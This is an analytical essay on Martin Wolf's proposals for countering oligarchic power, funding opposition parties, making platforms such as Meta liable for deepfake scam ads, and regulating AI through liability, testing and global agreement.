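Jan-Werner Müller (2025), a political theorist at Princeton, drew on Winters in *Oligarchs are more visible than ever. That also makes them more vulnerable*, published two days after Trump's inauguration. He argued that oligarchs who work in secret are hard to oppose, but those who stand next to the president can be blamed for scandals and broken promises. He correctly suggested that Musk might fail to deliver the efficiency he had promised.

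But voters may not be watching as closely as Müller hopes. Krugman guessed in November 2025 that many Americans did not know how much Musk earned from government contracts, and he thought grocery prices were doing Trump more harm. Early in the year, Wolf had put the odds at two to one that Trump would create a dictatorship, but by November he thought it was less likely than not.

Müller's main remedy is "countervailing power" from trade unions, civic groups and democratic politics. Wolf agrees that unions once provided it by combining the votes and money of many working people. He blames their decline largely on the loss of big factories and mines. Krugman is less fatalistic, arguing that a service economy can have strong unions if politics allows it, since about 70 per cent of workers at the delivery company UPS belong to one.

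### Funding the opposition

In February 2025, Wolf proposed another counterweight, better funding for Britain's opposition parties. In a column that Naked Capitalism's *We Must Fund Oppositions Properly to Save Democracy* quotes at length, he argued that these parties are too poor to prepare for government. In his view, relying on private money may leave them short and risks corruption, and think-tanks do not solve the problem because their priorities depend on wealthy donors. Parliament gave all the opposition parties together only £11.1mn for their parliamentary work in 2024–25, while Musk gave Trump's campaign roughly 18 times as much.

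Wolf suggested three ways the state could help parties develop policy. It could set up a department of the opposition, staffed by civil servants and outside experts. He admitted that this might compromise the civil service's impartiality and that it was unclear how several parties would share the department. The state could also pay for party think-tanks, as Germany does, or give parties money to commission their own research.

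Yves Smith, who runs the Naked Capitalism blog, called the column a "train wreck". She thinks schemes to "save democracy" are usually meant to keep populists out of power, or to tame them until they no longer threaten elites, especially the professional and managerial class. In her view, Wolf ignores the real cause of populism, an economic model that raised asset prices instead of wages. Some of her readers feared that official experts would teach every opposition party the same orthodoxy.

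That fear is reasonable for a department full of civil servants. It is much less reasonable for money that parties can spend as they like, since populist parties would get it too, and Wolf explicitly wanted to support parties he disagrees with. One reader who knew the British system also agreed with him about the basic problem. Before the 1997 election Robin Cook, the future foreign secretary, published a plan for tighter controls on arms exports. He had no research staff, so he didn't know that almost everything in the plan was already government policy.

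Wolf's proposal would help opposition parties write policies without relying on a billionaire, but they would still have to compete with private money. A billionaire could still fund parties' campaigns or own the platform where voters hear about them.

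## How would he make platforms and AI companies answerable?

Wolf's most specific proposal for holding technology companies to account grew out of a fraud that used his face. On 11 March 2025, a former colleague told him about an Instagram advertisement for a WhatsApp investment group that Wolf, who never gives investment advice, was supposedly running. The man in the advertisement was an AI-generated deepfake that looked like Wolf and sounded a bit like him.

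### The fake Martin Wolf

Wolf told the story that April in *Playing ‘whack-a-mole’ with Meta over my fraudulent avatars*. The Financial Times complained to Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, and Meta took the ads down after some back and forth. More appeared over the following weeks. Each time the newspaper reported one, Meta said it had removed the ad. Wolf also joined a new Meta scheme that uses facial recognition to find such scams, and he thought he was winning.

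Another colleague then searched Meta's public ad library and found more than 1,700 ads using at least three deepfake videos and a number of doctored photographs. Ten fake accounts had bought the ads, and new accounts appeared after Meta banned some of them. The ads had reached over 970,000 users in the European Union alone, a figure that Meta published only because EU rules require it. They were in English, so many British users presumably saw them too. Wolf did not know how many people had lost money.

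Meta replied that impersonating public figures breaks its rules, that it had removed everything the newspaper reported, and that scammers constantly change their tactics. When the newspaper approached the British culture department, officials pointed to Meta's own advertising policies. Wolf could not believe that a company with Meta's money and AI tools was unable to do better, and he asked who would do it if Meta could not.

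By November the deepfakes had gone. Wolf credited the facial recognition scheme and concluded in *We have to be able to hold tech platforms accountable for fraud* that Meta can stop such ads if it is determined to. That conclusion goes a little beyond his evidence. He had already joined the scheme by April, while the ads were still appearing, so either it took time to work or something else helped. Facial recognition also doesn't stop scams that feature an invented adviser. But Meta acted effectively only after many complaints from a major newspaper, and most people don't have that kind of support.

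### What Meta earns from scams

In the November column Wolf drew on internal Meta documents that Reuters had obtained. In late 2024 Meta expected to earn about 10 per cent of its annual revenue, or $16bn, from ads for scams and banned goods. Its safety staff estimated in May 2025 that its platforms were involved in a third of successful scams in the United States.

Wolf was most troubled by the incentive. According to Reuters, Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95 per cent certain of fraud. Below that level, it charged suspicious advertisers more. An ad that was 90 per cent likely to be fraudulent could therefore run, at a higher price. People who clicked on it were then likely to see more scams, because the algorithms showed them more ads like it.

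Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave "a selective view" and that the company fights fraud aggressively. He also told Reuters the 10 per cent estimate was too broad because it included many legitimate ads. The higher price has a more innocent explanation too, since it may deter some fraudsters. But it is an odd penalty, because Meta earns more from those it doesn't deter.

Wolf pointed out that many of the people running these scams are victims too. Traffickers advertise well-paid office jobs, then take the recruits to guarded compounds in Myanmar or Cambodia and force them to defraud strangers under threat of torture. About 500 Indian citizens had recently escaped from one compound near the Thai border.

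Wolf would let people who lose money to fraudulent ads sue the platforms for the full amount. He wrote that the ads "will surely disappear" once people can do this.

Suppose an advertiser that may be a fraud pays a platform £10,000, and the fraud would cost users £100,000. Without liability, the platform makes money however suspicious the advertiser looks. If it had to repay the victims, a 50 per cent chance of fraud would cost it £50,000 on average, so it would refuse the ad. It would break even at a 10 per cent chance. But if victims claimed only a fifth of their losses, the break-even point would rise to 50 per cent. Many victims of fraud are too embarrassed to come forward, so Wolf is too confident that the ads would disappear, though a 50 per cent threshold would still be much stricter than one of 95 per cent.

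The stricter threshold would also hurt honest advertisers. If a platform refused every ad with a 20 per cent chance of being fraudulent, four out of five of those ads would be genuine. Wolf would accept this for financial ads. He thinks Meta should reject any that it cannot show to be legitimate "to a very high degree of probability", as he would expect of a publisher. This seems fair, because investment firms usually need a licence, which a platform can check. It would be a bad rule for political opinions, because there is no licence to check.

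### What the law allows

Wolf complained that nobody can hold platforms liable for the content on their sites. This is closest to the truth in the United States, where section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what someone else posted. Even there, he overstates platforms' immunity. In June 2024 a federal appeals court let users sue Meta for allegedly breaking a contractual promise to act against scam ads. The same month, a judge refused to dismiss a case brought by the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest, whose face had appeared in fraudulent ads on Facebook. The judge thought Meta's own advertising tools might have helped shape the ads.

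In the EU, a platform loses its protection from liability if it knows about illegal content and does not remove it quickly. This rule does little to stop repeated ads, because a company can take down each one after a complaint and stay protected while new copies appear.

The EU moved towards Wolf's position in the same month as his column. On 27 November 2025 the European Parliament and member governments provisionally agreed that banks could recover the money they refund to fraud victims from a platform that had known about the fraudulent content and left it up. This is weaker than Wolf's proposal, since a platform would pay only if it had ignored a warning. Financial advertisers would also have to show the largest platforms that they were authorised, which is close to what he wanted.

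Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims who were tricked into sending money, up to £85,000 a claim. The platforms contribute nothing, so in Britain Wolf's proposal would often move the cost from banks to platforms. The Online Safety Act 2023 relies instead on a regulator, Ofcom, which can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue. For Meta, the maximum fine would be about as much as the $16bn it expected to earn from scams and banned goods in one year. The act's duties on illegal content took effect six days after Wolf first heard about his double, but its duties on paid-for scam ads were not yet in force when he wrote in November.

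### From scams to AI

In his 17 June 2026 column, Wolf wrote that after the "terrible experience" of social media, we cannot rely on the self-restraint of the people who create AI. He wanted humans to answer for the decisions that machines make, especially in war and biological research.

He had explained why a week earlier in *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, published in The Irish Times. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had announced the "non-human corporation", a company that AI could run without people. The law already treats companies as persons, but a court can imprison a chief executive who commits a crime. Wolf sees no equivalent punishment for a program, which cannot suffer or bear moral responsibility. He also asks who would be accountable for war crimes if AI directed an army of robots.

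Wolf argues that "owners, managers and officials" should face civil and criminal penalties for damage caused by AI. He includes the programmers, the managers of companies that sell AI and the people who use it in institutions, but doesn't say how to divide the blame. Suppose a hospital buys an AI system that recommends drug doses, and a patient dies from a wrong dose. If the developer hid a known fault and the hospital told its doctors not to check the doses, both deserve punishment. Blame is harder to assign if everyone was careful and the system failed in a way no test had revealed. A court could still make the developer pay damages, as courts often do with defective products, but it would be unjust to jail a manager for something she could not have foreseen.

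Making owners liable is the most radical part of the proposal, because shareholders can normally lose no more than they invested. The shareholders of a listed company include millions of people saving for a pension, so Wolf presumably means the owners who control it. A founder who holds most of the votes, as Musk does at SpaceX, could reasonably carry more liability than a small shareholder.

The threat of damages also deters a company less if it couldn't pay them in full. Suppose releasing a model six months early would earn a company $300mn, with a one in ten chance of doing $5bn of damage to other people. The average damage is $500mn, so a company that had to pay for all of it would wait. But a start-up worth $1bn can lose only $1bn, so its average loss is $100mn and it would go ahead. Wolf's worst fears include lethal pathogens and attacks on the computer systems that everyone depends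 on, and even the largest company might be unable to pay for the damage from those.

This is a good reason to test AI before its release as well as punish people afterwards. Wolf wants testing similar to that for new medicines. Yet he had used medicines to make the opposite point in *The threat and promise of artificial intelligence*, published in May 2023 (Wolf, 2023). A drug has a known target, the human body, and a known goal, some kind of cure, whereas AI can change almost anything. He thought that working out its effects in advance would be like trying to understand the printing press in the fifteenth century.

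He has not explained how he overcame this objection, and it is still a good one. A drug trial gives a fixed substance to people with an illness and compares them with people who did not get it. An AI model has many uses, and its developer may update it every few months. Testing makes more sense for dangers we can name in advance. Testers can check whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen or break into a power company's computers, but they could not learn from a trial whether it would weaken democracy.

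Wolf also thinks the rules must be global, because otherwise a company that tests carefully will lose to one that does not. The EU is regulating first, and he thinks people trust it partly because they expect business to have less influence over it. But he wants the United States and China to be the "keystones" of any agreement. In the 10 June column, he suggested they negotiate an AI disarmament treaty covering the biggest dangers.

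He takes part of this argument from the historian Niall Ferguson, who sees two arms races, one between a few companies and the other between the United States and China. Ferguson thinks Washington leaves its companies alone largely because it fears losing to China. If he is right, the United States will not control its own industry until the two governments reach a deal. Wolf does not say how either side would check that the other was keeping to the deal, which would be harder than counting missiles because a copy of a computer program is much easier to hide.

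### Who gets to decide

Wolf ended his 2017 column on the technology giants by saying the industry had done "magical things" but "nobody elected it master of the universe". The letter *Martin Wolf, we sure don’t need a Basel Committee* quotes these lines. In June 2026 he wrote that people rightly believe the future is too important to leave to a few "tech masters", just as war is too important to leave to generals.

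Some readers told Wolf he had no right to comment because he is not an expert, and he cheerfully admits to knowing "next to nothing" about AI. In the first of his June columns, he compared himself, a little cheekily, to the medieval Jewish philosopher Maimonides. His point was that even the greatest sage cannot fully understand God, but that this is no reason to stop trying.

His more serious answer is that democracy is "a shared political project", so everyone has a right to debate how to manage a dangerous technology. He says this was also true of the atomic bomb. The example is awkward, because the American government built the bomb in secret and voters had no say until after it had been used, but the principle is sound. An engineer may know much better than Wolf how likely a model is to fail, but that doesn't entitle her to decide how much risk everyone else should accept.

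Wolf adds that once social media had harmed young people and public information, technology owners lost any right to decide. That harm is a good reason to distrust them, but he doesn't need it for his argument, because they would be unelected even if their record were perfect.

The 2017 letter expressed more concern about the regulators. It cited the Basel II banking rules, which treated assets with top credit ratings as so safe that banks could fund them with about 60 times as much borrowed money as their own. Many top-rated mortgage securities then collapsed in the crisis of 2007–08. AI testers could make the same kind of mistake, and an official certificate might make everyone else less careful. These risks are a reason to keep developers liable even after their models pass the tests.

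It is less clear that voters want to use their right to decide. Wolf hopes that fear of disruption will create room for regulation. Female Invest's *It’s clear we won’t regulate AI for safety’s sake* is more pessimistic. It argues that most people encounter AI only as consumers and are not pressing politicians to act. On the day Anthropic launched Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, the journalist Shakeel Hashim noted that no major news site had the story near the top of its homepage.

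The Italian journalist Stefano Feltri (2026), in *Fermare l'ia?*, thinks democracy will decide anyway, and sees the first signs in protests against data centres. He expected an appeal for action on AI, signed by thousands of economists, to achieve nothing, because he thought no two economists agreed on whether to ban more powerful models, make the state a shareholder or encourage competition. Wolf's right to take part in the debate does not settle any of those choices either.

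### Can anyone slow AI down?

Wolf has changed his mind about what to attempt. In his May 2023 column, he compared humanity to Faust, who bargained with the devil for knowledge and power. He argued that "we will not halt this revolution" because even if some countries stopped developing AI, others would carry on. He gave the example of China, which gave up projecting naval power in 1433 and was eventually defeated by other countries' navies. In January 2025, he took DeepSeek's success as proof that knowledge spreads, which also means that more countries have to join any agreement.

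On 10 June 2026 Wolf wrote that we should certainly try to regulate AI, but that "in all probability, the attempt will fail". Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that Anthropic, a leading developer, had by then suggested that slowing AI development might be good for the world, provided that its global peers agreed and somebody could enforce it. The company made the suggestion only days after filing to sell shares to the public, and its critics have long accused it of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by saying how dangerous they are. Wolf still took the warning seriously, writing that if even Anthropic was afraid, everyone else had more reason to be.

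In September, a researcher left Anthropic, warning that the pace of AI development posed an existential threat, possibly within a decade. Executives at rival companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed outside audits, according to Folha de S.Paulo's *Os dez dias que fizeram soar o alerta sobre IA* (2026). Cabrita-Mendes (2026) reported in *A IA ‘má’ chegou ao mundo muito mais depressa* that industry leaders were asking for regulation and a slowdown, but that Trump and China both refused because they did not want to lose ground to rivals.

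Wolf sided with those who wanted to slow innovation in his column *‘I told you so’ will be too late*, which the Irish Times published on 21 September 2026. According to its summary, reducing the speed of innovation is hard, "both practically and politically", but right. In 2023 he had written as if there was little point in trying. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since it may be possible to slow something that nobody can stop.

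In *É inteligente abrandar a IA?* (2026), the economist Filipe Garcia objects that if today's leading companies slow down, they only give time and resources to those that don't. This is a strong argument against slowing down alone, but it is also why Wolf wants a global agreement. His Financial Times colleague John Thornhill gives a reason for caution even without such an agreement. In *Going faster will only slow AI down* (The Straits Times, 2026), he warns that a disaster could cause a furious public backlash and excessive regulation. That should worry the industry as a whole, but a single company may still hope that any disaster will happen at another company.

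### More competition or less?

Wolf wants more competition between technology companies, yet he also blames "fierce competition" for making AI hard to control. A company with five rivals might lose its customers to them if it spent an extra year on testing, a risk that a monopolist doesn't face.

These views are easier to reconcile if every company has to pass the same tests. Drug companies compete hard, but none can get ahead by skipping trials. Liability works in a similar way, because a company that skimps on safety has to pay for the damage. Without such rules, breaking up a large AI company might well make competition more dangerous.

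A slowdown is harder to reconcile with competition. If only the leaders slow down, their rivals can catch up, as Garcia says, and the market may become less concentrated, but if everyone slows down, the leaders may keep their lead longer. Competition law also generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, which is another reason for governments to set the limits.

Testing could favour the largest companies too. If testing a model cost $50mn, a company with $10bn in revenue would spend 0.5 per cent of it, while a start-up with $100mn would spend half. There is some evidence from privacy law that regulation can have this effect. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers soon after the EU's data protection rules took effect in 2018, and that the market for those suppliers became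 17 per cent more concentrated. In the drug industry, small companies often sell a promising medicine, or the whole business, to a large one that can afford the final trials. Wolf's testing regime could similarly encourage the acquisitions that he wanted to discourage in 2017.

Liability may have the opposite effect at first, because a large company has more to lose in court than a start-up that can go bankrupt. But a government that wanted to ensure victims got paid would probably make every developer buy insurance, which small companies might struggle to afford.

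Wolf has not addressed this problem. Exempting small companies would be risky, because a small company can make a dangerous model. It would be better to exempt models that cannot do much harm and to charge small developers less for testing the rest. American drug regulators already waive the application fee for a small company's first medicine, though the company still has to show that the medicine is safe and effective.
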